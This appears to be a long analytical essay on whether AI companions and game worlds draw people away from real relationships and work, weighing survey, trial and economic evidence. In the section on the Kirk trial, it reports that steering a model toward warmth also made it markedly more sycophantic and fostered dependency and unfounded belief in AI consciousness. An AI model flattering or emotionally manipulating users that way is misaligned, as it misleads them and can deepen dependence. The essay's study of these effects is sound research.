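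Some philosophers have argued that people with their training would resist the biases. Löhr reports evidence against this in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Löhr tested were only slightly more consistent than other people across versions of the scenario. Among those who chose reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of laypeople had ignored or embellished part of the story. One philosopher refused because a girlfriend would be sad. The 77% of philosophers who leaned towards refusing in a 2020 survey may also have been answering different questions, and the survey's editors wonder in PhilPeople's *Editors' thoughts* whether they should have asked about rationality instead.

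No one seems to have replicated De Brigard's cases in a large study, and cross-cultural work has barely started. In a study published in 2021, Inglis asked people at a Chinese university whether it would be a good future if every sentient being were plugged into a machine that gave constant pleasure, with no simulated world. 5.3% said yes. This suggests that reluctance to trade everything for pleasure is not confined to English-speaking countries. However, the question differs from Nozick's case because it involves no illusion, and respondents may have imagined the pleasure as dull.

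In a newer experiment without machines, Arrieta and Bolte (2023), in *Red or Blue Pill?*, asked participants to choose on behalf of someone called Alex, who in some cases would never learn whether he had got what he wanted. Arrieta Zefferino, in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, reports that 42% of participants treated welfare as independent of beliefs, 22% treated it as depending only on beliefs, and 29% cared about both beliefs and facts. So about 70% gave some weight to facts that a person might never discover.

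Smith also doubted that anyone answering a questionnaire can think like a person who really faces the choice. The reply in the encyclopedia is that detachment helps when judging what is good for people. That is a fair philosophical point, but it doesn't help predict what people will do when offered a real product. Wenger and colleagues' empathy experiments come a little closer to a real choice, and the modest majorities who picked a human reply also suggest a moderate preference for the real thing.

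### Reality, pleasure and familiarity

The pattern is easier to see with the cases in order of how many people chose the machine:

| Case | Respondents | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Boris, both lives equally happy | 81 | 10% |
| Nozick's question, put to philosophers | 1,642 | 13% |
| Nozick's question, put to students | 79 | 16% |
| A permanent machine for oneself | 140 | 42% |
| Already in the machine, real life not described | 24 | 46% |
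| Already in the machine, real life in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, machine much more enjoyable | 77 | 55% |
| Already in the machine, real life very different | 24 | 59% |
| Family and friends all in their own machines | 101 | 68% |
| Already in the machine, real life in prison | 24 | 87% |

Almost nobody wants the machine when it offers no extra pleasure, so these results show little sign that people like unreality for its own sake. A majority of respondents choose the machine only when reality would be much less pleasant, very unfamiliar, or without the people they know. The most plausible reading is that most people moderately prefer reality, but pleasure, familiarity and company can each outweigh that preference. De Brigard is right that people are attached to the life they have, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because about half of his students would have left it.

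People also differ a great deal. Among students, 16% said they would enter Nozick's machine, and 22% of Arrieta and Bolte's participants gave weight only to beliefs. A company that sold illusions could succeed by selling only to such people, whatever the average person prefers.

The phrase "a preference for pleasing unreality" is therefore a little misleading. Someone who likes an AI companion because it never sulks would presumably like the same trait in a human partner. She accepts the unreality to get that trait. A critic can still object to a company that profits from this trade, but should not assume that users want to be deceived.

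### An hour at a time

No current product closely resembles Nozick's machine. *Paladins with muscle cramps* (Uszkai, Socaciu and Cernea, 2022) compares it with online game worlds such as World of Warcraft. As Vlad summarizes the argument, a game could match the machine only if it blocked all signals from outside and kept players unaware of where their experiences came from, and no game does either. Players can still hear the phone ring or feel hungry, and they know they are playing a game.

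Nozick did not object to part-time use. In 1989 he said the question was whether to enter the machine for life, and he allowed that a temporary visit might teach people things or give pleasures that were acceptable "in limited doses". His reasons for refusing are much weaker when applied to an hour's use in the evening. A nurse who plays a game after work has spent the day doing real things for real people, and her colleagues could describe her character in some detail. Someone could refuse the machine for life and still talk to an AI companion every night without contradiction. The surveys are therefore poor evidence about whether people would use such products or approve of their own use.

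Vlad argues that the option of part-time use makes the machine harder to resist. In Vlad's version, sessions are short, and users remember their real lives and can leave whenever they like. They try it for an hour, perhaps as a joke, and then start to find ordinary life disappointing. They get someone else to take over some of their family duties, see less of their friends, become lonelier and go back for longer, always believing that they could stop. Vlad thinks Replika fits this model well and expects many more people to accept a part-time machine than Nozick's. This is plausible for some users, but Vlad has no data on how many follow this pattern, and plenty of people play for an hour a night for years without progressing beyond that.

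The story does show an important difference, which is that the user never faces the large choice. Three hours every evening for 40 years comes to about 44,000 hours, or seven and a half years of waking life, but the user decides about only one evening at a time. In her heaviest recorded week, Ayrin spent about half her waking hours on ChatGPT, which is roughly how Boris had divided his life, though nobody had offered her that arrangement in advance.

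Status quo bias discourages people who have never used a companion from starting, but it can also discourage users from leaving. After a year of daily conversation, the companion is part of their life, and their position is closer to that of De Brigard's students than that of Nozick's readers. Leaving would mean giving up something familiar that may feel like a relationship. Subscriptions that renew by default add to the inertia, as Ayrin's did after she had almost stopped using ChatGPT. The same inertia would keep people in a habit that did them good, so keeping a companion is weak evidence about whether someone would choose it if they were starting now.

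## Wanting something more while liking it less

People can keep using something out of inertia long after it has stopped doing them much good. Addiction research suggests that use itself can also strengthen the desire for more, which is more worrying. Psychologists in this field distinguish wanting, the drive to seek an experience, from liking, the pleasure it gives. The two usually go together, but when they don't, a person may seek something more and more while enjoying it less. An AI companion with this effect would fit the charge's second premise, because it would attract people more strongly than its benefits warrant.

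### Wanting without pleasure

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the experiments that changed this view. Rats, like babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food harder without seeming to enjoy it more. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine in people, yet patients give milkshakes normal ratings even when they have become apathetic about such rewards.

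Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on these results. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more reactive to the drug and anything associated with it. A familiar street corner can then trigger intense wanting, even if the drug gives no more pleasure than before. This reactivity can last for years after the person quits. In one experiment they describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose and another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless and they had tried them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

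*Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that Robinson and Berridge put "wanting" in quotation marks because, unlike ordinary desire, it need not involve a conscious goal. This kind of wanting becomes extreme in only a minority of people. Robinson and Berridge report that 25–40% of those who try heroin become addicted, and that under 4% of patients prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use.

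According to an older theory, addicted people take drugs mainly to escape the distress of withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge accept that this happens but doubt that it is the main problem, because cocaine withdrawal is fairly mild and people often relapse months after withdrawal ends. The distinction between craving and withdrawal also matters for chatbots, since missing a companion when it is gone is closer to withdrawal than to craving.

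The gap between wanting and liking undermines revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they prefer. Suppose a woman opens a companion app 20 times a week in January and 30 times a week in June. An economist would normally infer that the app has become more valuable to her. That inference is reasonable if wanting is proportional to liking, which *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* describes as the normal case. But if she wants the app more while enjoying it less, the company's records will show the same increase in visits.

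However, falling enjoyment does not prove she is making a mistake. A medical student may enjoy anatomy less every week and still be right to study it. A critic also has to show that no other benefit makes up for the lost pleasure.

### Turning a model's warmth up and down

The month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues is the most direct attempt to measure wanting, liking and benefit together in people who talk to chatbots. It tested relationship-seeking AI, which are models that show personality, simulated feeling and personal investment to build a bond with the user. Such a model might joke, confide in the user or claim to have had its own experiences.

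To vary this behavior precisely, Kirk and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activity. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. The researchers trained an extra list, called a steering vector, to add to the numbers at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta. The model then continues from h + λv, where h is the original numbers, v is the vector, and λ is the strength of the adjustment. They trained v on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one, until adding v made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely.

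The trial used five steering strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaves normally, while positive values make it warmer and negative values make it colder. The trial used steering instead of simpler written instructions because users can talk a model out of its instructions. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different manner, instructed models shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, and steered models by less than 0.25.

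As a side effect, the vector raised the model's score on a sycophancy test from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of strengths than the trial used. The warm models therefore probably agreed with people more as well as being friendlier, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation, with about 400 at each strength. Participants discussed a randomly assigned topic, either personal matters, such as health and relationships, or UK policy debates. Half the models had access to earlier conversations, which made little difference to most results. A separate trial gave 1,506 people a single session and surveyed them again about a month later.

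### How far liking fell

After each conversation, people rated how engaging the model was from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated warm models 11 points higher than cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

Ratings of warm models fell only slightly, by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. Just over half of the narrowing in the gap came from ratings of cold models, which rose by 0.19 points per session. People still found the warm models more engaging at the end.

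The table gives the average difference that warmth made, with every outcome on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Outcome | Warm models minus cold models |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Felt understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
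| AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

Warmth increased the measures closest to liking and the measures closest to wanting by similar amounts, so these averages show no sign of a gap. The two sets of measures also did not diverge at different strengths of warmth. The model set to 0.5 was the most engaging, created the most attachment and led to the most interest in future companionship, while people found the model set to 1 somewhat off-putting. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human.

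Their evidence for a gap comes from changes over time. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations, which they call separation distress, rose by 1.9 points a week across all the models, slightly faster for the warmer ones. Meanwhile, people's sense that the model understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, again slightly faster for the warmer models.

Kirk and colleagues consider the objection that good relationships go through something similar, as the excitement of a new marriage fades and the attachment deepens. They answer that a deepening relationship should make people feel better understood. That is fair, but the rise in sadness has a simpler explanation. Most of it came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model altogether. Someone may be sadder about a last conversation than about a Friday one without having craved either. The question also measures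 distress at losing something, which resembles withdrawal more than the cue-driven wanting that Robinson and Berridge describe.

Interest in future companionship is probably a better measure of wanting. After a month of repeated use, warmth raised this interest by 5.8 points, adjusting for initial interest, but warmth in a single session had no significant effect a month later. This suggests that repeated use matters, although people were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

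They also looked for behavior that would back up the self-reports. At the end of the study, participants could say goodbye to the model or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, and 44% did it. Those who said goodbye had reported much more sadness at parting than those who didn't, averaging 66 against 36. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% of the single-session group said goodbye. But people said goodbye to cold models about as often as to warm ones, so much of this may be politeness or a sense of occasion.

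### One extra user in 23

Wanting and liking can diverge in some people even when the averages don't show it, so Kirk and colleagues estimated each person's trend in liking the model and in sadness at leaving it. Both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the model more without becoming sadder to leave it. The remaining 23% became sadder to leave the model while liking it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation.

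They then calculated how many people would have to use a warm model instead of a cold one for one more person to show the pattern. This number, which is 1 divided by the difference in risk, was 23, so the risk was about 4.3 percentage points higher with a warm model. Given the odds ratio they report, about 21% of people with a cold model showed the pattern, compared with about 25% of people with a warm one. Among 1,000 users, a warm model would add about 43 cases to the roughly 210 expected with a cold one.

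The effect was larger when warmth came with personal conversation, as it usually does with a real companion. Discussing personal matters with a warm model, rather than policy with a cold one, raised the risk from roughly 18% to 27%, or one extra case for every 11 people.

These figures are less alarming than the same rates of addiction would be, because the pattern is a much weaker condition. The classification depends only on the direction of each trend, so it includes people whose sadness rose slightly and whose liking fell slightly. That would explain why so many people showed "dependency" on a cold chatbot, often after debating public policy with it for a month.

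Sadness at parting rose for 68% of people, and liking fell for 41%. If these changes were unrelated, 28% of people would show both, but only 23% did. Wanting and liking therefore tended to move together in this sample, as they normally do. Some people may still have experienced a real separation between the two, and the comparison of warm and cold models suggests that warmth makes this more common, but most of the 23% are probably not good examples of it.

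Addiction research gives some reason to expect that the worst effects will occur in a vulnerable minority, and a trial of volunteers from the general population could easily miss them.

### No measurable benefit to health

If warmth increases demand, the second premise depends on whether it also benefits people. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact into separate scores for emotional and social health. After four weeks, warm and cold models had the same effect on emotional health, to within about 0.05 standard deviations either way. The estimate for social health favoured warm models by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Warm models improved mood slightly more right after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month.

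People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this was a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. Compared with the single-session group, those who discussed policy had improved and those who discussed personal matters had stayed about the same. This comparison was not randomized either, and it would be a little surprising if discussing policy with a chatbot improved emotional health.

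These results give the second premise limited support. Warmth made people more interested in AI companionship without making them measurably healthier or giving them more useful answers. But it also made conversations more enjoyable and made people feel more understood, which they can reasonably want for their own sake.

The change in beliefs about consciousness is harder to defend as a benefit. Most participants still doubted that AI is conscious, but a month with a warm model weakened that doubt, while a single session had no significant effect. The warm and cold models were the same system with different multiples of one vector added, so warmth gave people no good evidence about whether AI can feel. If warmth made the companion more attractive by leading people to think AI can feel, part of the attraction depended on an unsupported belief.

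Commercial models seem to have been moving towards the strength of relationship-seeking that has the greatest appeal. Kirk and colleagues had an AI model score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, and the scores rose by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a strength of 0.28, while appeal peaked at 0.5. Newer models may not have continued the trend.

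### Preferences that change with use

The things people use can also change their preferences. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices affect later ones. They expect the effect to be stronger with AI than with human confidants, because AI is always available and never tired or distracted.

Shi and colleagues rely mainly on a trial by OpenAI and MIT, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) first reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned some to personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, and others to non-personal topics or to whatever they liked. According to Shi and colleagues, among those who talked about personal topics, preference for human support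 fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%.

These are percentage points, as the full figures in Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, make clear:

| Daily topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
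| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

In relative terms, the share choosing AI for personal issues rose by over a third, while the share choosing a human fell by about an eighth. People could give several answers, so someone could add AI without dropping humans. Even after a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT, far more people would turn to a human than to a chatbot.

The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, but the non-personal group is almost as good a comparison. Its preferences hardly changed, so neither the passing of time nor familiarity with ChatGPT can explain the result. A more serious problem is that the groups differed at the start, when 31.6% of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap between groups of this size. The analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who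 enrolled, and people who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to drop out of the personal group. Shi and colleagues still found a clear effect after adjusting for initial preferences, but this does not fully solve the problem if the people who stayed were also easier to win over.

One innocent explanation for the change is that people tried AI and found that it worked. In two further experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people to choose between an AI and a stranger for a five-minute conversation about a recent emotional experience, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. People who talked to the AI rated its emotional support about 1.1 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. Among them, those who had originally chosen a human rated it as highly as those who had chosen the AI had expected to. People learn from experience in the same way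 when they come to like a new restaurant, and this would not normally be called exploitation.

Talking to a human also changed people's preferences. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, against 46% of those who had talked to a stranger. Shi and colleagues stress that using AI makes people more likely to choose it again, but their group sizes show that 68% of the people assigned to AI had wanted it beforehand, so that share barely changed. Among people assigned to a stranger, the share choosing AI fell from 62% to 46%. Most of the difference therefore came from this second group, who had found strangers much less judgmental than they feared.

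The month-long trial also offers some support for the innocent explanation. Fang and colleagues found that people assigned to personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Their preferences had moved furthest towards AI, apparently without a growing feeling that they needed it. However, these results are all self-reported, and the researchers did not track whom participants turned to when upset.

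In the British trial, Kirk and colleagues found that personal conversations raised interest in future AI companionship by 7.5 points more than policy debates did. Yet people rated the personal conversations 4.3 points less helpful on average, and that gap grew over the month. This is the best evidence against the innocent explanation that people wanted more AI support because they had learned that it worked, since their ratings of its helpfulness should then have held up. Some of the increase in interest may be because people who had only argued about policy never learned that a chatbot could offer companionship. The rest looks like demand that grew while the perceived benefit shrank, and people could act on that demand for years without deciding whether they approve of it.

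## Virtual worlds: addiction, well-being and lost work

The charge's third premise is that people who spend more time with chatbots take that time from relationships or work. Chatbots that can compete with either are only a few years old. Online game worlds are much older, so researchers have had longer to study what players give up for them, and the Chinese government has tried to restrict access to the games.

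### The forecast exodus

In 2007 the economist Edward Castronova published *Exodus*, a book about the millions of people spending their evenings in worlds like EverQuest and World of Warcraft. National Catholic Reporter's review, *Exodus to the Virtual World* (2022), quotes his warning that "the real world is losing people". In a summary on his website, Castronova compares the players to migrants and predicts that people will spend more and more time in virtual space as the technology improves. He suggests that if millions of people prefer a made-up place to a comparable real one, the fault may lie with the real one.

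Pew Research Center's *Online Games*, a note on a talk Castronova gave that year, cites a bolder prediction by the research firm Gartner that 80% of active internet users would have some kind of virtual identity by 2011. In an April 2016 update, Castronova said that each year seemed to bring more evidence for the exodus, citing the wave of applications that followed the Oculus Rift headset.

A decade later, few Americans use a headset. Gaming has grown to between two and three billion players, but most of them are visitors rather than migrants. *Digital Distractions with Peer Influence* (Barwick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed phone records for about 6,400 students at a Chinese university, a group that should be among the most likely to migrate. The students spent 93 hours a month on apps, including 12 on games, 22 on video and 33 on social media. Castronova seems to have been right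 that screens would absorb people's time, but mostly wrong about which screens. He did better with a less famous prediction, that people who socialize online would come to care more about their profiles than their cars.

### When gaming counts as a disorder

Displacement is most obvious in people whose gaming has damaged the rest of their lives. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association listed internet gaming disorder in its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, as a condition for further study. It proposed nine criteria, including preoccupation with games, irritability when unable to play, failed attempts to cut down, lying about how much they play, playing to escape a bad mood, and risking a job or relationship because of gaming. A person would have the disorder if they met at least five within a year and had significant distress or impairment.

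The World Health Organization added gaming disorder to the ICD-11, its classification of diseases, in 2019. The diagnosis requires that people lose control over their gaming, give it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continue despite the harm. The pattern must also seriously impair their lives and normally must last at least a year. Because the definition includes the displacement of other activities, anyone who has the disorder satisfies the third premise.

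Researchers disagree about whether gaming disorder exists, according to *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023). Some regard it as a common behavioral addiction and a major public health problem. Others call it the latest technology panic and think heavy gaming is usually a symptom of another problem or a way of coping with one. The answer affects what a critic can infer about games displacing work. If a man loses his job, becomes depressed and then starts playing ten hours a day, the game did not displace the job, and taking the game away will not bring the job back. Gaming could still prolong his depression, so both accounts can be true of the same person.

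Prevalence estimates for gaming disorder depend heavily on the criteria and the sample. In 2017 Przybylski and colleagues applied the DSM-5 criteria in surveys of about 19,000 adults and estimated that 0.3% to 1% of the general population might qualify. Stevens and colleagues pooled the published surveys in 2021 and estimated about 3%, which fell to about 2% when they kept only studies with stricter sampling.

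Small errors are part of the problem, because they matter a lot when a condition is rare. Suppose 1% of people have the disorder, and a questionnaire detects all of them but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. The estimated prevalence will be about 3%, and two-thirds of the people flagged won't have the disorder. Enthusiasts are easy to flag by mistake, because someone who loves a hobby may well think about it all day and use it to cheer up.

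Counting hours doesn't solve this, since researchers also disagree about how many are too many. Zendle and colleagues cite thresholds ranging from two hours a day to more than 30 hours a week. Egami, Rahman and colleagues surveyed people aged 10 to 69 in Japan for *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022* (2024). They found that 31% played console or computer games for at least an hour a day, but under 6% played for more than three hours. Zendle and colleagues' own cutoff is more than four hours a day on six days a week, and fewer than 1% of accounts in their Chinese data reached it in a typical week.

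The same amount of play can also be a problem for one person and not for another. Zendle and colleagues describe interviews in which people with gaming problems said that games got in the way of who they wanted to be, while dedicated esports players had built their lives around playing.

### A lottery for consoles

When the Nintendo Switch and PlayStation 5 ran short during the pandemic, Japanese shops held lotteries for the right to buy one. Egami and colleagues used these lotteries as something close to a randomized trial, comparing winners with losers. Of their 97,602 survey responses, 8,192 came from people who had entered a lottery.

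Winning a lottery for a Nintendo Switch reduced psychological distress by about 0.18 standard deviations. Winning one for a PlayStation reduced distress by 0.08 standard deviations, raised life satisfaction by 0.15, and added about half an hour of play a day.

These figures understate the effect of owning a console, because some losers owned one anyway and some winners never bought one. Egami and colleagues corrected for this by, in essence, dividing the effect of winning by the difference in ownership rates between winners and losers. If winning makes people 30 percentage points more likely to own a Switch and has an effect of 0.18, then owning one has an effect of 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60, which is roughly what they found. Owning a PlayStation reduced distress by 0.12 standard deviations and raised life satisfaction by 0.23.

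They also analyzed the same survey in the usual way, ignoring the lotteries. In two of the five comparisons, people who gamed more appeared slightly more distressed. The more likely explanation is that unhappy people play more games, but a critic with only those results might have concluded that games make people unhappy.

The benefit was smaller for people who played more than three hours a day, but Egami and colleagues do not report that playing this much was harmful. They also caution that nobody in the study went from hardly playing to playing all day, so the effect of such a change cannot be estimated from the lotteries.

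An effect of 0.60 is still surprisingly large for a games console. The correction assumes that winning affects people only by getting them a console, but in a shortage people may have enjoyed winning for its own sake, and repeated losers may have felt worse. The pandemic matters even more for the third premise, because many of the things a console might have displaced, such as exercise and evenings with friends, had already become difficult. Egami and colleagues accept that the benefit may be smaller in ordinary times.

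### Logged hours

People are bad at remembering how long they have played, so Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) obtained playtime records from seven game publishers for *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*. They matched these records to three surveys of 38,935 active players, conducted two weeks apart, and checked whether people who played more than they usually did felt better or worse in the following two weeks.

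Time spent playing had no noticeable effect on well-being. An extra hour of play a day predicted a rise of 0.03 points on a 13-point scale of mood and a fall of 0.04 points on an 11-point scale of life satisfaction, and both effects could easily have been zero. Vuorre and colleagues calculate that a typical player would need to play about ten more hours a day to notice any change in mood.

People's reasons for playing predicted their life satisfaction better than their hours did. A one-point increase in playing for its own sake, on a seven-point scale, predicted a rise of 0.18 points. A one-point increase in feeling pressured to play predicted a fall of 0.11 points, though this estimate was less certain.

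The study's main weakness is its sample. Between 0.1% and 3% of invited players answered, and those who later dropped out were less satisfied with their lives and felt more pressure to play. People with gaming problems may have been the least likely to respond. The study also could not detect harm that builds up over years, such as a missed promotion.

A smaller study, of 703 casual players in the United States, covered longer periods, with tests ranging from an hour to a year. Time spent on 150 Switch games over the previous two weeks again did not predict well-being, but the tests were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful effect.

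These results do not really conflict with the Japanese ones. Egami and colleagues measured what happens when people get a console they want, while Vuorre and colleagues measured what happens when established players, who had typically been gaming for 23 years, play a bit more or less than usual. A person may benefit from the first hour of play even if a third hour adds nothing.

Neither study measured displacement directly. But if gaming routinely made people lose friendships they needed, their reports of how their lives were going should have worsened somewhat. The average player's reports apparently did not worsen over a few weeks.

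### Young men and paid work

People can lose work without feeling any worse, especially if they did not like the work. Between 2000 and 2017, annual working hours fell by 10.9% among American men in their twenties and by 7.5% among men aged 31 to 55. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues asked whether better video games could explain some of the difference in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2020).

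Time diaries show that young men's recreational computer use, including gaming, rose by 2.7 hours a week between 2004–07 and 2014–17. But men who lose their jobs have more time to play, so the rise in gaming could result from working less. To separate cause from effect, Aguiar and colleagues first estimated how people divide extra free time. They compared states and industries that the Great Recession hit differently, and found that when young men's total leisure rose by 1%, their recreational computing rose by about 2.5%. They call recreational computing a leisure luxury because people spend a larger share of their leisure on it as they get more.

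On that basis, young men's additional leisure should have increased their computing by 22%. It increased by 60%, and Aguiar and colleagues attribute the other 38 points to better technology. Under standard assumptions about how people trade work against leisure, they estimate that young men would choose to work 2.2% less if games improved by that much. That is nearly half the decline in young men's hours in the diaries and nearly three-quarters of the gap that opened between them and older men.

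This effect is smaller than public discussion might suggest. Young men worked a little under 40 hours a week on average, so 2.2% is about 50 minutes a week. Aguiar and colleagues also say that games explain only a small part of the sharp fall in work during the Great Recession, which they attribute mainly to weak demand for workers.

A weakness of their method is that it counts anything that makes gaming more popular as better technology. If gaming had only become more respectable for men in their twenties, the diaries would look the same. Family support may also have changed what young men could afford to do. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the economists teaches, the share of young men without jobs who lived with a parent or close relative rose from 46% in 2000 to 67% in 2015.

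The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, raises a different objection using an earlier version of the diary figures. Young men without jobs spent 2.5 more hours a week on games than before, but they also spent 4.7 more on education and looking for work, and their total leisure fell by 4.8 hours. For them, games seem to have replaced television and other pastimes. This is good evidence against the exaggerated picture of young men who have given up on work to play games all day, but weaker evidence against the economists' estimate, which concerns how many hours young men choose to work. The recession also put many people out of work who wanted jobs, so the men without jobs in the later period may have been keener to find one.

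Even if the estimate is right, it does not show that anyone was harmed. In the economists' model, people work less because their free time has become more valuable to them, which makes them better off. The model assumes that gaming is not habit-forming, which Aguiar and colleagues say they cannot test with their data. Erik Hurst, one of the four, was more worried in a 2016 speech about what would happen when these men reached their thirties and forties with little work experience.

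### Grades and first salaries

Barwick and colleagues provide stronger evidence that play can deprive people of something they will later want. They linked the students' phone records to their grades and first salaries. To separate the effects of phone use from those of being a lazy or unhappy student, they used two events that changed how much students played but were unrelated to the university. One was the 2020 launch of the hit game Genshin Impact, which affected students who were already heavy gamers more than others. The other was a 2019 government limit on gaming by minors, which kept some students' younger friends offline.

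An increase of one standard deviation in app use lowered grades by 0.36 standard deviations and starting pay by 2.3%, or about 120 yuan ($17) a month. Location data show that heavy users spent less time in study halls and were more often late or absent, which may help explain these effects. They also slept less. The estimates cover all apps, but both events worked through games, so gaming probably accounts for much of the effect.

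Because the university assigned roommates at random, Barwick and colleagues could also measure how phone use affected other people. An increase in roommates' phone use lowered a student's grades by more than half as much as an equal increase in the student's own use, partly because the habit spread and partly because the room became a worse place to study. A student who never plays can therefore get lower grades too, although critics of immersive systems usually worry about the user.

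### China's limits on minors

If games displace work, restricting them should bring some of that work back. In November 2019 the Chinese government limited people under 18 to 90 minutes of online play a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned play between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 it cut the limit to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

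Zendle and colleagues studied the effect of the 2019 rule using data on seven billion hours of play from games built with Unity, a widely used game-making tool. The share of accounts that played heavily in a given week was 0.77% before the rule and 0.88% after it. They do not think the rule backfired, since heavy play rose by as much or more in several other countries, including Belgium and Sweden. They also found no reduction after the 2021 rule.

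They think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective, but the data hardly support that conclusion because they do not include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of play on its games in 2020. If minors made up the same share of heavy players in the Unity data, and all of them had stopped, the figure would have dropped only from 0.77% to about 0.72%, which is less than it ordinarily changed from week to week.

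Wang (2026), in *Restricting Video Games in China*, used a national household survey that records ages to compare minors with people just over 18, before and after the 2021 rule, and found that minors' gaming fell sharply. In an earlier draft, Wang estimated that high-school students' total internet use fell by 56 minutes a day, about a fifth of the previous average. The share who played daily fell by 8 or 9 percentage points, from 24%. But surveys suggest that about a third of minors got around the limit by using a parent's account.

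The students did not clearly study more, and their grades did not detectably improve. Wang also examined mock exam results for 19,203 final-year students in one city, some of whom had turned 18 during the term and could play freely again, and found no robust effect on scores. The survey also contained hints that minors' mental well-being got slightly worse.

Minors spent some of the freed time on other apps. In *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, a separate analysis of app data, Wang found that minors' use of social media and e-books rose after the limit, while education apps lost users.

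This is the most direct test of the third premise for game worlds, and the result counts against it. Most of the hour of play that teenagers lost had apparently not been replacing homework. However, the survey included fewer than a thousand people of high-school age in each round and relied on students' own reports of their class rank, so it could have missed a modest improvement. It also measured effects only in the first year or so.

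Wang's results are compatible with the damage that Barwick and colleagues found at university. Chinese high schools and parents supervise teenagers closely, so gaming may take little time from their studying. University students decide for themselves whether to go to the library. Barwick and colleagues also measured time on all apps, whereas a limit on games leaves people free to watch short videos instead. Barwick and colleagues estimate that extending the three-hour weekly limit to university students would raise starting pay by 0.9%, but that may be too high if students switched to other apps, as the teenagers did.

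### Headsets and projected companions

Almost all this evidence concerns games on ordinary screens. A headset could displace more of a person's other activities because it shuts out whoever else is in the room, but it is also hard to wear for long. In 2022, Biener and colleagues had 16 people do their normal jobs in virtual reality for a five-day week and compared it with a week at a desk. The participants found the headset week more demanding and frustrating, and reported considerably more eye strain. Two other volunteers gave up on the first day. Those who continued adjusted somewhat during the week, and lighter headsets should help, but discomfort probably explains much of why so few people have moved into virtual worlds.

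Augmented reality avoids part of this problem by adding images to the real room. Some apps already let users see a companion's avatar in their bedroom through a phone camera. *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (Petrova, 2026) describes two experiments by Gupta, Saxena and Kataria on how this might affect people.

In the first study, 167 students imagined feeling lonely and talking to a chatbot. Those who read about an empathetic chatbot expected to feel better afterwards than those who read about a more generic one, but also less connected to other people. In the second, with 350 students, some imagined that the companion was sitting next to them in augmented reality. This made them feel closer to it and expect both a greater improvement in mood and a greater loss of connection.

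The headline about destroying social ties goes much too far, because nobody in either experiment used a companion or lost touch with a friend. The students predicted how they would be affected, and people tend to be poor judges of how new experiences will affect them. Their answers may also reflect the common opinion that talking to a machine makes people withdraw. A proper test would randomly assign people a projected or text-only companion, then record how often they saw their friends over several months.

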